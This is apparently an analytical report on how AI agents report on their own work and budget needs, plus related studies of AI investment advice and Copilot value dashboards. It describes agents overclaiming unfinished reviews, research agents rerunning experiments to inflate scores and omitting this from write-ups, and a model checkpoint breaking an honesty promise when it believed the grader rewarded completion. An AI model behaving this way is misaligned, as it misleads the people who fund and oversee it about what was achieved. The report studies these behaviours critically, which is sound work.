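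The folders were the same in both conditions, but the larger operation found about 40 percent more problems. This is the fourth step of a reporting loop, observed under controlled conditions. The example is fairly benign because the additional findings were real, like the extra Danish cases of Legionnaires' disease.

Misleading reports fell from 276 of 600 runs to 183 when agents used subagents, because more of the reviews were complete. Among incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent. The reviews that were still incomplete with subagents may have been the harder ones, so this rise does not show that subagents make an agent less honest. Still, a principal can pay for better coverage and have little reason to trust the reports where coverage falls short. Paying for a stronger model may not help either, since Smyth and colleagues found that capability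 had no effect within the Claude and GPT families on how often incomplete reviews were misleading.

### Estimates of the work that remains

A request for more money depends on a forecast as well as an account of past work. *BAGEN* tested such forecasts with five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that take several searches to answer, real software bugs, and a simulated electronics distributor with limits on time, storage and cost. The procedure had four steps:

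1. An agent attempted the task while a log recorded what it spent on each turn.
2. The experimenters showed the same model the log up to a certain turn, with a summary of the spending so far.
3. The model gave a lower and an upper bound for what the task still required, or declared success within the budget impossible.
4. The experimenters compared the answer with what the agent had gone on to spend, and repeated the exercise for other turns.

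In all 20 pairings of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than they were too high. On runs that succeeded, the best pairing gave a range containing the true figure about half the time, and the worst never did. The experimenters had asked for ranges as narrow as possible, which helps explain why so many missed, but not why the misses were mostly too low.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and their predictions dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at estimating how much of the budget it would need. Within a setting, weaker models were more optimistic.

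An agent with this bias does not ask for too much at once. In the cheap-talk model its bias *b* would be negative, because each request is smaller than the true need. But its low estimates can lead a principal to approve one extension after another. Suppose the hospital considers a project that is worth $80,000 to it and will really cost $100,000, and the agent always estimates 60 percent of the remaining cost. In thousands of dollars:

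| Request | Amount requested | Total approved | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 84 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 97.4 | 2.6 |

The project is worth $80,000, so the head of security would have rejected it at $100,000. She approves it at $60,000, and when the money runs out, she is asked for another $24,000. From this second request onwards, finishing costs less than the project is worth, so she is right to continue even if she ignores the money already spent. Her only mistake was the first approval. A project that cannot succeed is worse, because every extension is wasted. *BAGEN*'s results on failing runs suggest that an agent would often keep predicting success until most of the budget had gone.

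The project in this table required $100,000 from the start, but the agent revealed that need in instalments. The totals follow the budget equation exactly, with *n* = 60 and *k* = 0.4, so an auditor who applied Hardt's ratio test would wrongly conclude that each dollar of spending generated 40 cents of new need. To distinguish new need from need that was revealed late, the auditor would have to know whether the later requests covered the original task or something new.

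*BAGEN* also used the logs to test a simple remedy, stopping a run the first time the model reports that success is impossible. This rule would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but in runs that went on to succeed, 6.6 percent of its estimates wrongly rated success impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 would have saved the least and had the fewest such false alarms, at 2.2 percent.

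The rule saved less on short runs and almost nothing on the search questions. It also failed to stop 42 to 63 percent of the failing runs, because the model never labeled them impossible. The savings don't include the cost of asking for an estimate on every turn. Even so, before approving an extension, a principal would benefit from asking the agent whether the task can still succeed and taking a "no" seriously.

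Training can improve the answers. *BAGEN* trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked examples from the puzzle with the correct answers, and its accuracy at predicting success or failure rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Its cost ranges improved less, and after further training with reinforcement learning they contained the true figure 47 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed completely, with the model either declaring every task impossible or giving answers in an invalid format. A vendor that rewards its system for accurate forecasts will therefore need to check what the system has learned to do to get the reward.

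### Research results that improve with more runs

More spending can also make useless work look successful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had agents invent a method for training language models. The benchmark was a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

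Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's rules. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

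The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

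If an agent reports only its best run, a bigger budget can produce a larger reported improvement even when the method is worthless. Suppose such a method scores 50 on average, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of two runs will average about 50.6, the best of ten about 51.5 and the best of a hundred about 52.5. The additional defects in OverclaimBench were real, but here spending can raise the reported score without finding or fixing anything, and the higher score then looks like a reason to keep spending.

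Epoch AI's reviewers caught the problem because they had the transcripts, the original code and a human result for comparison. A company that funds its own research agents may have none of these. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations of research agents use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. A principal depends least on the agent's own account in such tasks.

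Newer models failed to match the human paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, but it didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several poor experiments. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. The evidence shows that several current models can inflate their results without being told to impress anyone, but it covers only one research problem, so it doesn't establish how often research agents do this.

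### Learning what the grader rewards

Smyth and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain some of this overclaiming, but they did not test this. In this kind of training, an automated grader often scores the model's work. If the grader cannot distinguish a finished task from a convincing description of one, it will reward both. The researchers note that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

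*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models change their behaviour to suit the grader. This is difficult to observe because a model that aims for the grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

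Højmark and colleagues created that belief by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of programming and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then leans towards the style it believes the grader rewards, the difference between them measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the users'.

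The documents had to contrast the two parties' preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. To test the contrasting version, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

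They then applied it to checkpoints from a run in o3's training that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, increased during training, though more in some evaluations than in others. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training.

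The late checkpoint's rate was also close to 87 percent before it had read any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, possibly because both drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the results cover only coding tasks and one kind of promise. But the results suggest how bias could enter the reports of a system that has no stake in its budget. A sycophantic model responds to wishes that an investor reveals in the conversation, whereas a reward-seeking model can learn during training what a good report says. If it learns that a good report says the task is finished, it will tend to overclaim regardless of who reads the report. If a vendor retrains its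 system to increase renewals, customers' decisions to renew serve as the grade.

### Putting the agent's budget at stake

None of these four designs made an agent's future funding depend on its report. OverclaimBench's reviewers could not win a further budget, *BAGEN*'s models gave their estimates after the spending was over, Epoch AI's agents had a fixed allowance, and the o3 checkpoints had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an agent would exaggerate a need to get more resources. Zhou and colleagues' experiment on stated confidence comes closer because stating higher confidence could lead to selection, but selection did not fund another round of work and another report.

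A more direct test could use existing materials. An agent could review part of a folder with a known number of planted defects, then report how much more processor time the rest required. For half of the agents, chosen at random, the report would determine the next allocation. The others would receive the same allocations on a schedule that did not depend on their reports. Because the experimenters would know where the defects were, they could compare each reported need with the true need over several rounds.

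Telling an agent about the stakes would create another problem, because the agent might think it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model took the situation for a test, treated a stated grader preference as a trap, and deliberately chose the other option. An agent that reads "your budget depends on this report" might respond in the same way and request less than it would in ordinary work. Their method suggests avoiding this by training one copy of the model on documents in which funders reward reports of large needs, and another on documents in which funders reward reports of small ones. If the two copies then requested different amounts for the same folder, the difference would come from what they believed about funding.

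## Experiments on AI investment advice and the managers who take it

A hospital that gets a request for more AI monitoring may well ask a different AI system whether to pay for it. That system's answer looks independent because the system earns nothing from the vendor's contract. The answer would be less useful if language models favour AI over the alternatives, repeat what the user already believes, or defend a project because money has already gone into it. Researchers have tested models for all of these faults, and some have also measured how people's decisions change after they consult a model.

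### A preference for AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to 11 models. They began with 100 open requests for advice on investment, study, careers and startups, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", and asked for five ranked recommendations. An AI option appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place. It appeared in only 41 percent of investment lists, but in nearly every list about what to study or what kind of company to start.

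Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear on such a list. A good adviser might often put AI first while the industry is growing quickly. The wording of the prompts probably matters too. Every prompt asked for the current top, best or most promising options, and the researchers cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. They use "pro-AI bias" only where they can compare a model's estimates with official records and the estimates are more favourable for AI-related options than for comparable ones.

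For salaries, the researchers matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs from US government records by year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2 percent. The AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more, according to the records, which leaves an excess of about 7 percent.

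Some of that excess may not be an error. The records give the prevailing wage, the standard rate for a type of job in an area, but employers can pay more. Two jobs with the same occupation, state and pay level will almost automatically have similar prevailing wages. If employers pay AI specialists well above the standard rate, a model that had learned this would look biased. The title swap shows that an AI title changes the estimate but, as Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what the job would really pay under the other title.

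A test on college programmes avoids this problem because its benchmark is the number of degrees and other credentials that each programme awarded. The researchers matched 304 annual records from AI programmes with 304 from related computing programmes. The models overestimated awards by about 28 percent more for AI programmes than for the others (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 46 percent). Many programmes are tiny, and 209 of the 608 records show no awards. To calculate ratios, the researchers added one to every count, so a model that predicted one award where there were none was off by a factor of two. The excess was smaller, at about 15 percent, among programmes with a figure for the previous year. A general optimism about AI may affect the models' estimates mostly when they have little other information.

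All 11 models favoured AI in both the salary and the college estimates. They probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 separate experiments would be.

None of this shows that a model favours its own budget. A model doesn't gain computing power by overestimating an AI engineer's salary, and it would presumably make the same mistake about a competitor's engineers. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether a model would overestimate the benefit of more AI monitoring compared with, say, two more analysts, which is the important question for a reporting loop. If a model overestimated that benefit by 10 percent and the two options cost the same, the hospital would choose wrongly only when the analysts were better by less than 10 percent, so each mistake would do little harm. However, the mistakes would all favour monitoring, and over a decade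 of close decisions the hospital could end up with a lot of software and few analysts.

Older models also favoured particular products. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for investment advice in thousands of invented scenarios. The recommendations were heavily concentrated on a few products, and Apple and Microsoft shares were favourites across the models. Prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it. The bias could be towards familiar names more than towards any technology. A model with the same bias might recommend the best-known security vendor to everyone.

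### Advice that follows the reader's opinion

A model may also recommend AI because the person asking is already keen on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, encourages this kind of sycophancy. People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers such people would choose. If raters pick an agreeable answer slightly more often than an equally accurate one that contradicts them, agreeing earns a higher reward and the model learns to do it more. This can happen even if the raters neither want flattery nor notice that they are rewarding it.

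Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, measured sycophancy on financial questions with known answers, which the models had to work out from documents such as company filings. They compared eight models' accuracy with and without various additions from the user. The results for three of the models on one set of questions, FinanceBench, were as follows:

| What the user added | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
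|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| A claim that the first answer was wrong | 91% | 83% | 71% |
| A different, incorrect answer | 87% | 69% | 71% |
| Personal preferences that conflicted with the correct answer | 49% | 55% | 24% |

User preferences reduced most models' accuracy far more than open disagreement, which did little or moderate harm. The researchers wrote the preferences to conflict with each correct answer, so these results are close to worst cases. On a harder set of tasks, the same treatment did not reduce Opus 4.5's accuracy. Depending on the model, 52 to 85 percent of the incorrect FinanceBench answers did not acknowledge the influence of the user's preferences, so a reader would often have had no warning of the error.

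A reporting system that keeps notes on its readers could have this problem even if nobody types an opinion into it. Zhao and colleagues tested a version in which the model looked up the preferences with a memory tool. The harm was smaller but still there: GPT-5.2 scored 79 percent, Opus 4.5 scored 73 percent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39 percent. Using another model to remove the preferences from the prompt also recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

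Results were more reassuring for clear-cut fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), simulated investors asked seven models about legitimate, risky and fraudulent investments. Half asked neutrally and half said they were already enthusiastic. Warnings about fraud averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones on a scale from 0 to 5, although Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken them. No model endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, while 13 to 14 percent of human participants did when they played the adviser.

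When the investors pressed their case in a second message, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Outright reversals occurred in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

Part of this resistance may come from a general tendency to withhold endorsement. The models endorsed ordinary index and bond funds only 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the human advisers. Budget requests are also much less clear-cut than fraud. A promise of 40 percent a year with no volatility is almost certainly false, but a hospital may have good arguments both for and against watching another 2,000 devices. Sycophancy could more easily affect a model's answer in a case like that, although in Powdthavee's experiment the models did not give way more on the less obvious frauds.

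### Defending a failing investment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in a 1976 experiment. Participants played a company executive who funds research in one of two divisions, learns years later how that division has performed, and then divides a second budget between the two. Some participants made the first choice themselves, and others inherited it. Those who had chosen the division and then learned that it had done badly gave it the most new money.

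Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating Staw's finding. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the study's entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. This human tendency, which language models might have picked up from their training text, is therefore less certain than its fame suggests.

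Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran it 6,500 times, with the model in four different roles:

| Model's role | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sole investor | Its own earlier choice had failed | Gave that division $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Sole investor | Its own earlier choice had succeeded | $14.41 million |
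| Sole investor | A predecessor's choice had failed | $5.18 million |
| Sole investor | A predecessor's choice had succeeded | $14.19 million |
| Adviser to a vice-president | Division had failed, he wants to reinvest | Supported him in 0% of trials |
| Adviser to a vice-president | Division had failed, he wants to switch | 12.6% |
| Adviser to a vice-president | Division had succeeded, he wants to reinvest | 5.6% |
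| Adviser to a vice-president | Division had succeeded, he wants to switch | 85.8% |
| Two copies deliberating | One decides, the other advises | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
| Two copies deliberating | They decide as equals | 99.2% |
| Executive attached to a failing division | No comparison group | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

As sole investor, the model did the opposite of Staw's participants. It moved money out of the failing division, and slightly more when it had made the failed choice itself.

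The adviser results are hard to interpret. The model never supported reinvesting in a failing division, which looks sensible, but it rarely supported moving money out of one either. After a success, it nearly always supported moving the money to the other division, although it had kept most of the money in place when it acted as the investor. Barkett and colleagues present this study as further evidence of rational behaviour, but the results could equally mean that the measure of support does not capture what the model was recommending.

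In the trials with two copies, the earlier investment had always failed, and the copies exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. A single investor had put less than a quarter of the money back after a failure, so the 99.2 percent rate is striking. The copies may have reinforced each other's first suggestion, but the experiment did not test why they escalated. For each group, the published results give the same figure for how often it escalated and for the share of money it gave to one of the divisions. Those shares do not match the overall average, so the amounts for each group remain uncertain.

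In the last role, the prompt described a vice-president who had championed the failing division for over two decades, was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to that division. The model gave the division at least 60 percent of the money in 97 percent of trials. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split because they had no version of the story without these pressures. The result looks at least as much like acting out a conflict of interest as like escalation, because the stock options give the character a reason to fund the division regardless of what he has spent on it before.

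Studies of newer models also disagree. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for a sunk-cost effect (being more willing to continue because of past spending) and found essentially none under any of 12 conditions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) measured how long models kept pursuing a goal that was no longer the best one. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models' persistence ranged from very low to very high.

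The evidence is stronger when a model is given a record of failed work rather than a story about a company. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a history of searches that had led nowhere, and compared them with agents whose history contained neutral documents. In eight of nine models, the agents were significantly less likely to change strategy after the failed searches. The drop was largest in a Qwen model and ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in the other seven. People are thought to escalate partly to justify their own decisions, but the Qwen model seemed to switch even less when the prompt described the failed work as someone else's. Perhaps a long record of one approach simply makes more of the same the most likely continuation.

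The hospital's monitoring system is more like these search agents than like the invented vice-president, because it would write each report with its earlier reports and searches on file. If it kept recommending an approach that had found nothing for a year, telling it to beware of sunk costs might not help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogBias* that such warnings slightly reduced accuracy on a group of judgement tasks that included sunk costs, although they tested only three older models.

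### The Nvidia forecasts

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment suggesting that managers neither ignore slanted advice nor correct for it, so such advice can do damage. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned some to consult ChatGPT alone and the others to talk in small groups. Then everyone made a second forecast.

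*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that managers who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than their first, while the peer group's were more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

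The control group discussed their forecasts with peers, and no group reconsidered them without help. The random assignment supports the claim that ChatGPT made managers more optimistic than peers did, by about $7.31. It cannot show how much of the $5.11 rise came from ChatGPT, because people might raise a forecast after a second look at a rising chart. The comparison with peers is useful for a hospital choosing between asking an AI system and calling a meeting, but less so for a manager who would otherwise have decided alone.

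The accuracy result is weaker than the result on optimism because everyone was forecasting the same price. Suppose both groups' first forecasts had averaged $140. The second forecasts would then average $145.11 with ChatGPT and $137.80 with peers. The peer group's average would have been closer if the share had ended the month at $135, but the ChatGPT group's would have been closer if it had ended at $150. Hundreds of managers give a fairly reliable estimate of how the forecasts moved, but they amount to a single observation of which group was more accurate.

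The choice of Nvidia also makes the cause of the optimism hard to identify. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, its share price had been rising steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. The optimism could have come from pro-AI bias, from sycophancy towards managers who were already hopeful, or from extrapolating past price rises. There is independent evidence for extrapolation. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, reports that models ranking shares by expected return relied heavily on past returns, and that changing the prompt reduced this only modestly. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents in a simulated market expected recent price rises to continue although the asset's underlying value was constant. Repeating the Nvidia experiment with a fast-rising share from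 another industry would help to separate these explanations.

Extrapolation alone could distort a budget. If a model extrapolated from the hospital's chart of confirmed events as these models do from share prices, it would forecast another large rise and recommend budgeting for it, even though the first rise came from wider coverage.

AI forecasts have improved since the experiment, at least for some purposes. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026), a startup's AI forecasts of company earnings beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. Fifty outcomes are a much better test of accuracy than one share price, but this test used earnings instead of share prices, and no managers took advice from the AI.

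### When AI advice helps

Unlike the Nvidia experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included an unaided group. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and a fund, forecasting a company's earnings and predicting the stock market. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

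The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without help, their decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

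With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of the considerations were supportive and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy reduced the benefit of the advice, but on average it did not leave people further apart than having no advice. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models. All were sycophantic, though less so than the chatbot with the extra instructions, and the researchers found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

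Conlon and Schwardmann think that people extract the useful information and discount the flattery they expect, much as Crawford and Sobel's principal corrects for an adviser whose bias she knows. Two of their results fit this explanation. Flattery beyond the usual level weakened the benefit, and people who used AI less than weekly, who presumably knew less about what to expect, moved less from their initial leanings. If the explanation is right, a hospital is most at risk from a system whose slant is new or has recently changed. But the experiment involved small sums and short chats, and nobody had a career or a department at stake.

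People in another forecasting experiment also became more accurate on average after seeing AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that when these participants saw one recommendation from a company's AI system and another from a personal AI assistant, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the company's system, 0.28 to the assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast in their final forecasts.

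AI advice can lower people's confidence as well as raise it. In the Nvidia experiment, managers seemed more confident after using ChatGPT, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants said they were more confident. But *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) described a 440-person experiment in which the AI's advice contradicted participants' judgements. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. A head of security who rejects the system's recommendation for more coverage may be right and still feel less confident in her decision than if she had agreed.

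Managers may also correct for AI's slant less than the general public does. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). These are self-reports, not observed decisions, but managers and executives often approve the budgets.

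Repeated advice can have more influence than a single experiment suggests. Suppose the head of security thinks $150,000 is about right, while the vendor's system and her own AI assistant both recommend $300,000. With the weights from the forecasting experiment, she would settle on about $248,000. If she treats that as her own estimate the following year and the recommendations stay the same, she will approve about $282,000, and the year after that about $294,000. By then she is within about $6,000 of the recommendation, even though she gives her own judgement about a third of the weight each year.

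## Evaluations of dashboards that put a value on AI use

Some AI products include a dashboard that converts use of the product into hours and dollars. A manager who consults it before renewing the licences is relying on the product's report about itself, so a dashboard can be part of a reporting loop even if no language model writes any of it. Managers who distrust an AI system's advice may still trust a dashboard because it seems only to count things. Microsoft publishes its dashboard formulas, so readers can work out what raises the reported values.

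### What a search is worth

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software. To help customers judge its value, Microsoft created a measure called Copilot assisted hours. The dashboard counts what employees did with Copilot over the past 28 days and credits each action with an amount of time. Summarizing an hour-long meeting counts as one hour, while searching for information or creating a document from scratch counts as six minutes. The dashboard then multiplies the total hours by an hourly wage, $72 by default, to get the assisted value. Each search therefore adds $7.20 to the total, and the meeting summary adds $72.

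The six minutes for a search come from Microsoft's own research, in which people retrieved information that much faster with Copilot than without it. Microsoft admits that its figure for creating documents is a broad estimate and thinks it is probably too low. The credit for meetings is harder to defend because it is the length of the meeting, not the difference in time between working with and without Copilot. Someone who skipped an hour-long meeting and read the summary may have saved most of an hour. Someone who attended and wanted a record saved the time it takes to tidy up some notes, and someone who would never have taken notes saved nothing, but the dashboard counts an hour for all three.

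"Assisted" is a fair word for this, and Microsoft describes the result as "a general estimate" of the time during which employees had help. But a finance director who sees $72 of assisted value will probably read it as $72 saved. Microsoft also encourages leaders to raise the figure and promises wider benefits from "working to increase your number".

### The customer-service example

Companies can build their own agents with another Microsoft product, Copilot Studio, and Microsoft values their work with a similar formula. Its example is a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month. In 5,000 of them, the agent cites documents from the company's records, two per session on average. In the other 5,000 it cites nothing. It resolves 3,000 of those, and in the remaining 2,000 the customer gives up or goes on to a human representative. The calculation has four steps:

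1. Each citation counts as one event, which makes 10,000.
2. Each resolved session without a citation counts as 1, and each escalated or abandoned one as 0.7, which makes 4,400.
3. The total of 14,400 events, at six minutes each, comes to 1,440 hours.
4. At $72 an hour, the assisted value is $103,680 a month.

The 2,000 escalated or abandoned sessions contribute $10,080 of this. Some of those customers may have got part of an answer, but the formula gives the same credit for a customer who got no help. For the 5,000 sessions with citations, the outcome does not affect the value. If the agent cites two documents to a customer who then gives up, the session is valued at $14.40, twice as much as one in which the agent solves the problem without citing anything.

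Changing the example shows what the formula rewards:

| Change | Effect on monthly assisted value |
|---|---|
| The agent resolves all 2,000 escalated or abandoned sessions | +$4,320 |
| The agent fails in all 3,000 sessions it had resolved | −$6,480 |
| The agent cites four documents at a time instead of two, with the same outcomes | +$72,000 |
| Every customer has to come back and ask again | +$103,680 |

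The reported value can rise without anyone gaming the formula. An update that made the agent more careful about citing its sources could raise the value by more than two-thirds, and most companies would welcome such an update. The count of resolved sessions also depends partly on the agent, because Microsoft treats a session as resolved if the customer ignores the closing question and the agent's own logic classifies the session as successful.

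The formula cannot give a negative result, because every term is a count multiplied by a positive number of minutes. A wrong answer that takes a representative half an hour to correct still adds at least four minutes of assistance. An agent that only did harm would not show a loss, just a lower assisted value than a more popular agent.

Figures from another Microsoft page allow a rough check. Microsoft puts the typical cost of a call to a human representative at $5 to $10, and the cost of a session in which an agent resolves the request at about 50 cents. The assisted value in the example works out at $10.37 per session, which is more than the call would have cost, even though representatives still had to handle some of those customers. Suppose the agent resolves 60 percent of the sessions with citations, as it does the others. It then spares representatives 6,000 calls, worth $30,000 to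 $60,000, so the formula overstates the saving by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.5. At 50 cents a session, the agent would still cost much less than the calls it replaces. The overstatement matters more when the company decides whether to expand to harder requests, where the margin is likely to be thinner.

Microsoft warns customers not to rely on theoretical time savings alone, which it calls the "time-savings trap". It advises them to measure an agent against a baseline for 90 days before deciding whether to expand or retire it. For customer service, it recommends recording contact volume, staff handling time, the cost of that time and customer satisfaction before the agent goes live. The worked example on the same page uses none of these figures. A company that had them could check whether its representatives were handling fewer calls. Even a good baseline does not show what would have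 happened without the spending, because calls may also fall for seasonal reasons or because the company fixed a faulty product.

### Past months that improved

In May 2025, Microsoft's *Copilot Dashboard* (2025), a notice to administrators, announced that assisted hours and assisted value would increase, "including for prior months". The dashboard would now include meetings for which employees had opened Intelligent Recap, a Teams feature it had previously left out. Microsoft planned the change for late June but postponed the general release to early December, according to *(Updated) Copilot Dashboard* (2025).

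Recalculating the old months was probably the right decision, since it lets a manager compare months counted the same way. But comparing the new dashboard with an old printout can mislead. Suppose a hospital's budget paper in July gave June's assisted value as $60,000, and in December the dashboard shows $80,000 for November. If the new method also gives $80,000 for June, the value was the same in both months, but a board member would have to look up June again to find out.

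A loss of data that autumn had the opposite effect, making the assisted hours too low from September 6 to November 3. A chart of 2025 could therefore show a dip and a recovery even if employees' use of Copilot did not change. Microsoft's *Alternate calculation for "Total meeting hours summarized or recapped"* explains how customers can estimate the missing meeting hours from August's figures.

### Three British evaluations of Copilot

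The British government tried out Copilot from autumn 2024 and published evaluations with quite different designs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 12 organisations. Two of them also evaluated their own trials: the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

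| Evaluation | Comparison | Measure of time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | None | Users' estimates of what they saved per day | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 2,535 staff without licences | Time that both groups said they spent on eight routine tasks | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | Users' estimates of each task without Copilot, and a few observed tasks | One-week diary | From 1.3 hours saved per task to 0.6 hours lost, and no robust evidence of higher productivity |

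The 26-minute figure is an average of users' own estimates. Of about 20,000 people with licences, 7,115 answered the survey. They chose from ranges running from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range, counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. Keen users were probably more likely to reply, since only 2 percent of respondents had not used Copilot at all, while about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who did not reply had saved no time, the average would be about nine minutes. That is surely too low, but the true average could be well below 26.

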